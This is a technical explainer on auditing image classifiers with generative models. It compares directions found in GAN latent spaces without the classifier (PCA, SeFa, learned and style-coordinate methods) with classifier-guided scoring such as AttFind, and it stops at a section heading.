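# Finding what an image classifier relies on: unsupervised GAN directions versus classifier-guided search

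## What a latent direction is, and what it means for a classifier to rely on an attribute

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several categories, such as smiling or not smiling, healthy or sick leaf, young or old face. Its accuracy on a test set does not show which visible features produce the score. A classifier of perceived age might respond to wrinkles, grey hair, eyeglasses or lighting, and several of these could give similar accuracy. Since about 2019, researchers have examined such classifiers with a second network, an image generator, which can redraw a face with one feature altered. If the score changes when the generator adds eyeglasses and changes nothing else, the classifier responds to eyeglasses.

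A more common tool is the heatmap, which highlights the regions of a picture that contributed most to the score. Lang and Mosseri (2022) point out in *Introducing StylEx* that a heatmap doesn't show whether a region's colour or shape mattered. It is just as hard to tell whether size mattered, whereas an edited image shows colour, shape and size.

### The generator and its latent spaces

The generator is usually one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used one to audit a smile classifier. A GAN consists of two networks that train at the same time. The generator G takes a list of random numbers, the latent code, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image, either from the training set or from G, and scores how real it looks. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*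 (2017) describes the simplest version, in which training adjusts the discriminator's weights to maximise a quantity and the generator's weights to minimise the same quantity. Nobody specifies which number should control hair or pose, so any structure in the latent codes is a by-product of training.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, adding an intermediate step to this design. An eight-layer mapping network first turns a random code z of 512 numbers (a point in Z space) into another list of 512 numbers, w (a point in W space). Each layer of the network that generates the image then receives its own "styles", computed from w, which adjust the strength of that layer's feature channels.

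The training data explain the detour. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Random draws from Z should then never produce one, so the mapping from Z to images has to bend around the gap, and a straight line in Z that lengthens the hair may also change the apparent gender. W does not have to match any fixed sampling distribution, and Karras and colleagues argued that the mapping network can therefore undo much of the bending.

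The style values form their own space, called StyleSpace. In StyleGAN2, the improved version that most audits use, a generator of 1024 × 1024 images has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how cleanly Z, W and StyleSpace separate facial attributes. They sampled 500,000 codes, labelled the resulting faces with 40 ready-made attribute classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough. They scored each space by how closely each coordinate came to capturing at most one attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. These scores cover only attributes that already had a classifier, and the purpose of an audit is often to find attributes that don't have one.

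### Moving along a direction

A direction is a vector n of length 1 in the latent space. The edit replaces the image G(w) with

G(w + αn),

where the step size α sets how far the code moves and its sign sets which way. A traversal is the series of images for increasing values of α, for example from −3 to 3.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a straight line through a 512-dimensional latent space can correspond to an attribute a person could name. It assumes that for any yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary separates the latent codes that produce the attribute from those that don't. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, the attribute's score should be roughly λnᵀz for some constant λ, and a step of α along n should change it by λα. To test this, the team labelled 500,000 generated faces with an attribute predictor and fitted a linear boundary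 to the clearest cases. With an older GAN, each boundary classified more than 95% of held-out clear cases correctly, but for the remaining faces the paper reports only that accuracy exceeded 75%. The flat boundary describes clear cases well but is less accurate for ambiguous ones, whose labels are also less reliable.

Among normally distributed codes of 512 numbers, fewer than one in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary, so a larger step α gives the generator codes that almost never occurred in training. Shen and colleagues found that faces generated from such codes no longer look like the same person.

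Entanglement, where one direction changes several attributes at once, is harder to avoid. When Shen and colleagues made a face older, their edit also added eyeglasses, and the two attributes are correlated in the training photographs too. Denton and colleagues found that their heavy-makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed hair length. If the direction n₂ of the unwanted attribute is known, one can subtract the component of the original direction n₁ along n₂ and move along n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ instead. This helped Shen and colleagues in Z space. However, perpendicular directions don't guarantee that attributes change separately in the images. In W space, the directions were already nearly perpendicular, so the subtraction changed almost nothing, and age and eyeglasses still changed together.

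### From a photograph to a latent code

A generator turns codes into images, so to edit a real photograph, an auditor needs a code from which the generator will reproduce it. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods for finding one. Either an optimiser adjusts a code for each photograph until the output matches, or an encoder, a separate network, predicts the code in a single pass. Optimisation usually gives a closer match, but encoders are much faster and their codes tend to respond better to editing.

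Neither method is exact. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, note that some photographs have no accurate counterpart in W space. Feeding a different w to each of the generator's 18 layers lets the optimiser adjust 9,216 numbers instead of 512, which brings the reconstruction closer but makes edits worse. In their examples, the bodies of edited cars warp. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their reconstructions were most faithful in StyleSpace and least faithful in W, and the order was reversed for how natural the edits looked. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a training penalty to StyleGAN2 that made the generator significantly easier to invert. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) still lists inversion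 as an open problem, partly because of mode dropping, the tendency of a GAN to leave out some of the variety in its training images.

These errors carry over into an audit. Suppose a photograph has a perceived-age score of 2.0, its reconstruction scores 1.2, and the reconstruction without eyeglasses scores 0.9. The edited image should be compared with the reconstruction, which gives an effect of 0.3. Comparing it with the photograph gives 1.1, because that includes the 0.8 difference introduced by reconstruction. Comparing with the reconstruction doesn't help if it has lost the detail the classifier uses. Lang and Mosseri warn that a visually similar image may lack subtle signs of disease that matter to a medical classifier. Denton and colleagues avoided inversion in their experiments by auditing only generated faces, but the findings then describe the classifier's behaviour only on generated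 faces.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image and then rebuilds it from noise in many small steps. Each image gets a semantic code, which the auditor edits, and a noise code, which preserves things like background and texture.

### Logits, counterfactual images and reliance

The audited classifier computes a raw number for each class, the logit, and then converts it into a probability. With two classes, a single logit ℓ is enough, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). This curve flattens at both ends. A rise in the logit from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73%, but a rise from 4 to 5 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. An effect that looks negligible as a probability may therefore be sizeable as a logit, and *Explaining in Style* (2021) uses logits to measure the effect of each edit. Denton and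 colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 and found larger effects on faces near the classifier's threshold, which is partly to be expected from the shape of the curve.

A counterfactual image shows what the input would have looked like if some attribute had been different, so that the classifier can be run on it. To be useful, the image must do more than change the classifier's output. Adversarial examples also change the output, by adding faint noise to the pixels, but they explain nothing about attributes such as eyeglasses or hair. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) specifies that changes should not be too subtle and that each image should ideally alter only one concept.

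A classifier relies on an attribute if its output changes when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put this into a formula. For an attribute C, an image I and a classifier f, the effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the attribute by intervention. This is not the same as sorting existing photographs by whether they show the attribute, because those photographs also differ in other ways.

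In Goyal and colleagues' simplest experiment, each image contained one bar, and the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so colour predicted the label. The researchers then switched the colour of each test bar and kept its position and width. The network's prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero and the network was not using it. TCAV, an explanation method that depends on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0.

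Bender and Morik trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. They made gender match the label in 98% of the photographs, intending the classifiers to use gender features instead of hair colour. Dataset statistics can suggest which attributes a classifier might use, but only an intervention can establish whether it does. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used face edits as interventions and found that an attractiveness classifier responded to pale skin but not to a necklace.

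The formula in this definition averages signed changes, so if eyeglasses made young faces look older to the classifier and old faces look younger, the effects could cancel. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid this by measuring necessity and sufficiency separately. Applied to perceived age, necessity is the probability that a face with eyeglasses that the classifier calls old would be called young without them. Sufficiency is the probability that a face without eyeglasses that it calls young would be called old with them.

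The other complication is holding "everything else" fixed. Goyal and colleagues could do this because they drew the bars themselves. A generator can only approximate it, and the approximation fails when attributes are entangled. Denton and colleagues note that when a score changes a lot along a direction, the classifier may be sensitive to the intended attribute or to something else the edit changed. What counts as "everything else" also depends on the question. They considered a change of hair colour appropriate when making a face look younger, but the same change would prevent an auditor from telling whether the classifier uses wrinkles or hair.

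### Two orders of work

Shen's and Denton's directions were both found by choosing an attribute, collecting labelled examples and fitting a boundary. An auditor can use such directions to check a suspected attribute, but has to search for attributes that nobody thought to label.

One way to audit the perceived-age classifier is to find the directions before using the classifier. The auditor extracts, say, 200 directions from the generator alone, for instance as principal components of its latent codes. The auditor then moves the same set of faces along each direction and records the average change in the classifier's logit. A person looks at the traversals for the directions with the largest changes and names what they see.

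Classifier-guided search uses the classifier from the start. The auditor begins with an arbitrary direction n, measures how the logit changes along it, and uses an optimiser to adjust n until a step of fixed size changes the logit as much as possible. Here too, a person has to look at the traversal and say what it shows.

Suppose that in both cases the faces grow older and acquire eyeglasses as the logit rises. The classifier may be using the skin, the eyeglasses or both. This example is plausible because in a user study of StylEx, a system that trains the generator with the classifier in the loop, every participant used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of a perceived-age classifier.

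Most of the GAN experiments on these procedures date from 2019 to 2022. The field has since moved largely to diffusion models, where the same problem arises. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested 6,144 directions, found without using the classifier, on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The direction most prominent in the images represented trains in general and revealed nothing about the classifier's decision. When they instead ranked directions by how often an edit flipped the classifier's answer, a direction representing a view down a receding railway track came near the top, with 40 verified flips.

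A direction can therefore visibly change the images without affecting the classifier's output, and a direction that does affect the output can still mix several attributes. The question is whether scoring existing directions or optimising a new one more reliably finds the attributes the classifier uses.

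## Finding candidate directions without the classifier

An auditor who scores a list of existing directions can find an attribute only if at least one of those directions changes it. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published several methods for finding directions using only a trained generator. Most wanted tools for image editing. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still presents the best-known method, GANSpace, as a way to control generated images and make them more varied. The methods all leave the generator's weights unchanged but differ in the criterion they use to choose directions.

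### Principal components of the latent codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. In Z space PCA has nothing to find, because StyleGAN draws z from a distribution that is equally wide in all directions. The mapping network reshapes this distribution on the way to W, where some directions are much wider than others. For StyleGAN the procedure is:

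1. Draw N random codes z₁, …, z_N and pass each through the mapping network to get w₁, …, w_N.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − μ)(wᵢ − μ)ᵀ.
3. Take the eigenvectors of C in order of decreasing eigenvalue and call them v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. The codes vary most along v₀, and each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones.
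4. Use each v_k as a direction, so that the edited code is w + αv_k.

BigGAN, a generator for the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet collection, has no mapping network and therefore no W. Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the outputs of its first linear layer, then used linear regression to find the direction in Z that matches each component. If xⱼ is the coordinate of sample j along a component, the matching direction is the vector u that minimises Σⱼ ‖uxⱼ − zⱼ‖². Finding the directions from a million samples on a high-end desktop computer took about 1.5 hours for BigGAN and 2 minutes for StyleGAN.

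A single component often changes several attributes. In a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, v₁ turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. StyleGAN passes w to each layer separately, so an editor can add v₁ at only some layers. Adding it at only the first three layers gave a fairly pure head rotation. Another component, v₄, changed age, hairstyle and lighting. Leaving out the first five layers removed most of the change in age and hairstyle.

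A person found these layer ranges by moving sliders and looking at the results. A generator with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of adjacent layers, so 100 components allow 17,100 edits. An auditor who doesn't want to search through them has to set the ranges in advance and accept more entanglement.

The auditor must also decide how many components to keep. For the FFHQ generator, the first 100 components accounted for 85% of the variance in W and the first 200 for 92.5%. The remaining components made only small adjustments to shape and tone. But an attribute that matters to a classifier can come fairly late in the order. Härkönen and colleagues found smiling at v₄₄ and eyeglasses at v₁₂ in one FFHQ generator. In a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, the same attributes were at v₁₄ and v₅. An auditor who looked only at the top ten components would therefore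 find eyeglasses only in the CelebA-HQ generator.

The suitable step size also varies between components. The first ten or so gave realistic faces up to about 2 standard deviations from the mean, but a later one that controls the roundness of the face worked up to 20. If the auditor moves every component by 2 standard deviations, the later ones may look unimportant only because the step was too short.

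Some side effects probably come from the training photographs. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background also became more like an open road, as in car advertisements. Their wrinkle edit aged adults but had no significant effect on children's faces, and their lipstick edit had little effect on men's. If half the faces don't change when the auditor applies the wrinkle edit, any score averaged over all the faces understates how strongly the classifier responds to wrinkles.

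### Eigenvectors of the generator's weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples and computed directions from the generator's weights. Their method, SeFa, examines the first operation that the generator applies to the latent code. In most GANs this is an affine map,

y = Az + b,

where z stands for the latent code under study, A is a matrix of learned weights and b is a fixed vector. Moving the code by α along a unit vector n gives

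A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn.

The added term αAn is the same for every image. The edit has no effect if An is zero and changes the generator's features a lot if An is long. SeFa therefore looks for the unit vector n that maximises ‖An‖².

The solution follows in a few lines. Since ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn and n must satisfy nᵀn = 1, the Lagrangian is

L(n, λ) = nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1).

Setting its gradient with respect to n to zero gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, which means

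AᵀAn = λn.

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAn = λn by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best n is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For more directions, Shen and Zhou take the eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues. The directions must be constrained to be perpendicular, because otherwise the best second direction would be the first one again. The computation takes less than a second.

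In StyleGAN, each layer has its own affine map, with its own matrix, that turns w into style values. The auditor chooses some layers and stacks their matrices A₁, A₂, … vertically, so the objective becomes ‖A₁n‖² + ‖A₂n‖² + …. The choice of layers determines which kinds of change can rank highly. In Shen and Zhou's car generator, directions from layers 0–1 tended to rotate the car, those from layers 2–5 changed its shape, and those from layer 6 onwards changed its colour.

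Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators how many of the top 50 directions from each group of layers caused an obvious change and how many were meaningful. For cars, the two counts were 10 and 10 for the earliest layers, 16 and 22 for the middle layers, and 22 and 34 for the last layers. According to the caption, the larger numbers are the meaningful directions, but the labels are probably swapped, since it is hard to see how a change could be meaningful without being obvious. Either way, most of the 50 directions from the earliest layers were useless.

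Ranking by size can also leave out attributes that a classifier uses. In an older GAN trained on celebrity faces, Shen and Zhou found no separate direction for eyeglasses. The closest one had the same scores as their gender direction, raising an attribute predictor's score by 0.55 for gender, 0.46 for age and only 0.09 for eyeglasses. InterFaceGAN, which relies on labelled examples, had a direction that raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24. Shen and Zhou attribute their result to eyeglasses being too small a variation for their objective. They removed eyeglasses successfully with StyleGAN, so the problem depends on the generator. But an auditor of the perceived-age classifier who used the older generator would have had no separate direction to test for eyeglasses, the attribute that StylEx's users named first.

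### How close SeFa is to PCA

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argue that SeFa is approximately PCA applied to the weights. PCA on the rows of A would subtract the average row and then take the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. SeFa takes the eigenvectors of AᵀA without subtracting anything. If A has m rows aᵢ with average ā, the relation between the two is

AᵀA = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ + m ā āᵀ.

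The sum on the right has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix, because the two differ only by a constant factor. SeFa and PCA therefore agree if ā is close to zero. If ā is large, the last term pulls SeFa's leading direction towards ā, which shifts the average of all the features, while PCA leaves out that shift. Zhang and Schomaker note that implementations of SeFa usually normalise A first. Dividing the whole matrix by one number doesn't change the directions, but rescaling each row separately can.

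Zhang and Schomaker also claim that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA give almost identical results when GANSpace has enough samples. This holds for a generator that feeds a normally distributed code z directly into a linear layer y = Az + b. The covariance of y is then AAᵀ, and mapping its principal components back to Z by regression gives exactly the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Their own text-to-image generator starts with such a layer, and GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN is similar.

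The argument doesn't carry over to StyleGAN. There, GANSpace analyses the distribution of the codes w, which depends on the mapping network, while SeFa analyses the weights that act on w afterwards. The two matrices need not have the same eigenvectors, and in practice the results differ. Shen and Zhou used both methods on a StyleGAN face generator and asked users which one changed a given attribute more adequately. Across 2,000 edits, users chose SeFa 59% of the time and GANSpace 41%. An auditor working with StyleGAN can reasonably run both and merge the lists of directions.

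### Directions learned by training

PCA and SeFa rank directions by size. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained two things together while the generator stayed fixed. One was a matrix D whose K columns are the directions. The other was a network, the reconstructor, which sees an image before and after an edit and has to work out which edit it was. Each training step goes as follows:

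1. Draw a code z, a direction number k between 1 and K, and a step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the pair G(z) and G(z + εd_k), where d_k is column k of D.
3. Let the reconstructor guess the direction, k̂, and the step size, ε̂.
4. Adjust both D and the reconstructor to reduce the loss

 cross-entropy(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|.

The cross-entropy term is low when the reconstructor assigns a high probability to the right direction. Training also adjusts the columns of D, which move towards directions that the reconstructor can tell apart. The step-size term prevents edits that are easy to recognise but useless because they turn every face into the same fixed image. Voynov and Babenko also fixed each column's length at 1, because columns of unconstrained length drove all images towards the same output.

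Raising K from 15 to 120 with BigGAN increased the share of directions that assessors found interpretable from 30% to 69%. Voynov and Babenko's explanation is that the recognition task is too easy with few directions, so the directions can remain mixtures. However, a larger K often produces duplicates. Training also takes much more computation than SeFa. For a face generator with K = 200, they ran 200,000 steps with ten image pairs each, or 4 million generated images.

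To test the directions, eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at traversals from ten starting images. They marked a direction as interpretable if it worked consistently and affected only one easily named factor. The table gives the share of positive marks for random directions, the latent space's coordinate axes and the learned directions. The last two columns show how often a reconstructor recognised the direction.

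| Generated images | Interpretable: random | Interpretable: axes | Interpretable: learned | Recognised: random | Recognised: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet objects | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The row for celebrity faces is the most relevant to audits of face classifiers. Training raised the recognition rate there from 60% to 90%, but the learned directions were hardly more interpretable than random ones. A high recognition rate doesn't rule out entanglement, because a network can easily recognise a direction that always adds eyeglasses and grey hair together.

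Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, pursue the same aim without a reconstructor. They apply K directions to a batch of codes and record how each edit changes the output of one of the generator's intermediate layers. Let cᵢᵏ be the change in these features when direction k acts on code i. Training minimises

−log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(cᵢᵏ, cⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(cᵢᵏ, cⱼˡ)/τ) ],

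where sim is the cosine similarity and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The numerator grows when the same direction has similar effects on different images. The denominator grows when different directions have similar effects, so a low loss requires edits that are consistent across images and distinct from each other. This kind of objective is known as a contrastive loss.

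LatentCLR can also learn a small network that computes a different direction for each latent code. This makes the edits more flexible, but the auditor no longer has a single vector to apply to every face. Training 100 directions for StyleGAN2 took about 12 minutes on two graphics cards.

Yüksel and colleagues report that participants found 82% of 32 BigGAN directions meaningful. This figure counts every answer except "No", and it seems to come from the question about obvious changes. When asked about meaning, participants answered "Yes" for an average of 14.37 of the 32 directions, or 45%. In a comparison on faces, LatentCLR, GANSpace and SeFa mostly changed smile, age and lipstick scores by similar amounts. The exception was smile removal, where SeFa lowered the average score only from 0.74 to 0.50, while GANSpace reached 0.05 and LatentCLR 0.11. The three methods' step sizes are not directly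 comparable, so SeFa's smaller change may partly reflect a shorter step.

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, ask for independence: the effect of moving along one direction should not depend on the position along another. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions along two directions and G is one value in the output image, this means

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²G/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the penalty is the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries. For a whole image, Peebles and colleagues compute the penalty for each output value and take the largest.

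Computing H in full would be slow, so they estimate the penalty with random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1. The diagonal entries of H contribute the same amount to vᵀHv for every such v, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Any variation in vᵀHv must therefore come from the off-diagonal entries, and its variance equals twice the penalty. A finite difference gives vᵀHv from three images:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(x + εv) − 2G(x) + G(x − εv)] / ε².

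The team kept BigGAN fixed and adjusted a set of perpendicular directions until the penalty was low. Two random vectors per step were typically enough to estimate the penalty. For golden retrievers and churches, the resulting directions changed rotation, zoom and colour, although extreme zooms sometimes also changed the background behind the dogs.

Independence between directions doesn't guarantee that each one changes only one attribute. When Peebles and colleagues also used the penalty to train a generator on simple scenes containing two objects, one latent coordinate controlled the colour of both, even though the two colours varied independently in the training images. A direction with no visible effect also satisfies the condition perfectly, so a low penalty alone is a poor reason to list a direction.

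### Single style coordinates

With StyleGAN2, an auditor can skip the search for directions and use the coordinates of StyleSpace directly. Each edit raises or lowers a single style value, usually in units of its standard deviation. Wu and colleagues found that the style values that control the conversion to colour have no local effect, which leaves the 6,048 values that act on feature maps as candidates. AttFind, the search procedure in StylEx, works through coordinates of this kind.

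To find coordinates that act locally, Wu and colleagues computed where in the image each one had its strongest effect, then compared that area with regions such as hair, mouth and clothes outlined by a segmentation network. A coordinate counted as local if it affected the same region most strongly in the majority of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region. In the face generator, 1,871 coordinates (about 31%) met this test, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. The local face coordinates were spread very unevenly across regions, with more than half affecting clothes or hair.

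Only some of the local coordinates were meaningful to a person. Of the 20 most local coordinates for each region, the team judged 17 meaningful for hair but only 6 for the eyes.

Wu and colleagues then looked for coordinates that control a given attribute. They used ready-made classifiers to collect 1,000 clear examples of each of 26 attributes, ranked the coordinates by how consistently their values differed from the average, and inspected the top 30. They found at least one suitable coordinate for 16 attributes, including exactly one for grey hair. No single coordinate worked for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones".

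This is partly an advantage for an audit of perceived age, because the auditor can test one possible cue at a time, such as changing grey hair without making the whole face older. But a classifier might respond only when several cues occur together, such as grey hair and wrinkles, and changing a single coordinate would then have little effect.

The large number of candidates is a practical problem, since many of them do nearly the same thing. More than 300 coordinates affect hair. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, select a smaller set. They move each coordinate up and down in 128 images, measure how much the image changes, and group coordinates that change it in similar ways. The selected set P should then maximise

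coverage(P) + λ Σ_k log(1 + total size of the changes in P from group k).

Coverage measures how similar the selected coordinates are to all the others. Because the logarithm grows more slowly at higher values, a second hair coordinate adds less than the first coordinate from a new group. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular. For these functions, a greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the coordinate with the largest gain, always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. With λ = 0, the top 25 coordinates covered only two regions of the face, and larger values of λ spread them over more regions. Measuring the image changes takes about an hour.

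### Ratings of interpretability and entanglement

Simsar and colleagues compared their submodular selection with GANSpace and SeFa. They showed 25 participants the top ten edits from each method and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how disentangled and how meaningful the changes were. Participants rated the submodular selection highest on both. It scored 4.32 for disentanglement, compared with 2.91 for SeFa and 2.46 for GANSpace, and 4.20 for meaningfulness, compared with 3.26 for SeFa and 3.45 for GANSpace.

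The submodular selection's lead is large, but it is little evidence for the selection rule itself. Simsar and colleagues edit single style values, while the other two methods edit in W, and they attribute their method's advantage in disentanglement to this difference. A comparison with randomly chosen style coordinates would have been useful. GANSpace was also run with default settings, apparently without the layer ranges that Härkönen and colleagues chose by hand for each component.

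Measurements with attribute classifiers support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues adjusted edits for gender, grey hair and lipstick so that each method changed the intended attribute by the same amount, then measured how much the other attributes changed. Editing a single style coordinate changed them less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did at every strength. GANSpace's grey-hair edit also aged the rest of the face. Like the team's scores for whole latent spaces, this comparison covers only attributes that already had a classifier.

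The ranking of the spaces also seems to hold for StyleGAN3. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) repeated Wu and colleagues' analysis on that model, and StyleSpace again scored higher for disentanglement than Z and W.

Independent component analysis (ICA) may improve the directions in W somewhat. PCA finds uncorrelated coordinates, whereas ICA looks for statistically independent ones, which is a stronger condition. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled, and that replacing PCA with ICA made them better and less entangled. This is a little surprising because Härkönen and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's principal coordinates were already almost independent. But those coordinates also looked nearly normally distributed, and independent normal coordinates scaled to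 equal variance stay independent when the axes are rotated, so near-independence is weak evidence that the PCA axes are the right ones.

### What none of the methods measures

None of the methods in this section uses the audited classifier, so replacing a perceived-age classifier with a smile classifier would leave the directions and their order unchanged. An auditor can therefore reuse one list for any number of classifiers, which saves time when the list took hours to compute. But a direction's rank doesn't measure its importance to any of them. PCA favors directions along which codes vary widely, SeFa favors those that greatly change the generator's features, and the submodular selection favors those that make large and varied changes to the image. A direction that adds small earrings could decide a classifier's output and still rank near the bottom of all three lists.

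Work on diffusion models since 2025 has kept this division of labour. In a diffusion autoencoder such as Bender and Morik's, the semantic code replaces w, and an auditor can collect codes and look for directions among them in much the same way. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested 6,144 candidates on their train classifier, twelve times as many as PCA can extract from a 512-dimensional W. Some GAN methods transfer better than others. PCA needs only a sample of codes, but methods such as Voynov and Babenko's generate new images at every training step, which is slow with a diffusion model because each image takes many passes through the network. SeFa's derivation covers a single affine map at the start of the generator, whereas a diffusion autoencoder uses the semantic code again at every denoising step.

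## Scoring the candidates with the classifier

Sorting the candidate directions by their average effect on the classifier's output may produce a repetitive list. If five style coordinates all add eyeglasses and the classifier responds to eyeglasses, that attribute can fill the first five places. AttFind, the search procedure *Explaining in Style* introduced as part of StylEx, reduces this repetition by dropping images from the comparison as it searches.

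### AttFind step by step

AttFind makes a separate list for each class. To find what makes a face look old to the perceived-age classifier, the auditor sets the class y to "old" and collects images that the classifier calls young. The auditor also chooses a threshold t and the maximum number of attributes, M. The search then runs as follows:

1. Edit every image x along every style coordinate s, once upwards (d = +1) and once downwards (d = −1).
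2. For each edited image x̃, compute the change in the logit of class y, Δ[x, s, d] = C_y(x̃) − C_y(x).
3. Average Δ[x, s, d] over the images still in the set. Call the result Δ̄[s, d].
4. If Δ̄[s, +1] and Δ̄[s, −1] are both positive, set both to zero.
5. Add the coordinate and direction with the largest Δ̄ to the list.
6. Remove every image for which this edit raised the logit by more than t. These images count as explained.
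7. Go back to step 3 with the remaining images and coordinates. Stop when the list has M attributes or no images remain.

The edits themselves don't have to be repeated, because only the averages change from one round to the next.

Step 4 removes coordinates with inconsistent effects. If adding eyeglasses makes a face look older, removing them shouldn't do the same. When both directions raise the "old" score, it is probably because both damage the image. All the images start as "young", so an edit that merely disrupts the classification will tend to push it towards "old". But the rule can also discard a real cue. A classifier of chest X-rays might score both very dark and very light images as abnormal, and AttFind would then discard the coordinate that controls brightness.

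### Why removing images changes the list

Suppose an auditor has four images and three directions, a, b and c, and sets the threshold at 1.5. The table gives the logit changes.

| Direction | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean of all four | Mean of images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| b | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

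Ranking by the mean returns a and b as the top two. Both work on images 1 and 2, so the auditor learns nothing about images 3 and 4. AttFind also starts with a, but then removes images 1 and 2 because a raised their logits by more than 1.5. On images 3 and 4, c has a mean of 2.0 and b only 0.1, so AttFind picks c second, and a and c together explain all four images.

The result depends on the threshold. If it were 3 or higher, direction a would explain no images, so nothing would be removed and b would come second again.

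Direction b may still affect the classifier's output. If a adds eyeglasses and b turns the hair grey, the classifier relies on both attributes, but the search stops after a and c because no images are left. If AttFind doesn't list an attribute, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on it.

AttFind is a greedy algorithm, like the one that Simsar and colleagues used to select style coordinates. The guarantee of reaching 63% of the best possible value doesn't apply to AttFind, because it picks the direction with the largest average change, not the one that explains the most new images. It would pick a direction with changes of 10, 0, 0 and 0 (mean 2.5) over one with changes of 2, 2, 2 and 2 (mean 2), although the first explains one image and the second explains four.

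Removing images doesn't guarantee different attributes either. In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) moved this kind of search to a diffusion autoencoder trained with the classifier. One of their classifiers recognised cells treated with a drug that scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. All the directions the search selected showed this scattering. Bourou and colleagues suggest that the images, with only two colour channels, offered too little variety. It's also possible that the classifier used only the scattering.

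van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in a different software framework and ran AttFind on 250 faces. For the perceived-age classifier, they found the same top four attributes as the original: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, eyeglasses and white hair. They had copied the weights of the original generator and classifier, so their result confirms that the search is reproducible, but a newly trained generator might give a different list.

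### Searching eigenvectors instead of coordinates

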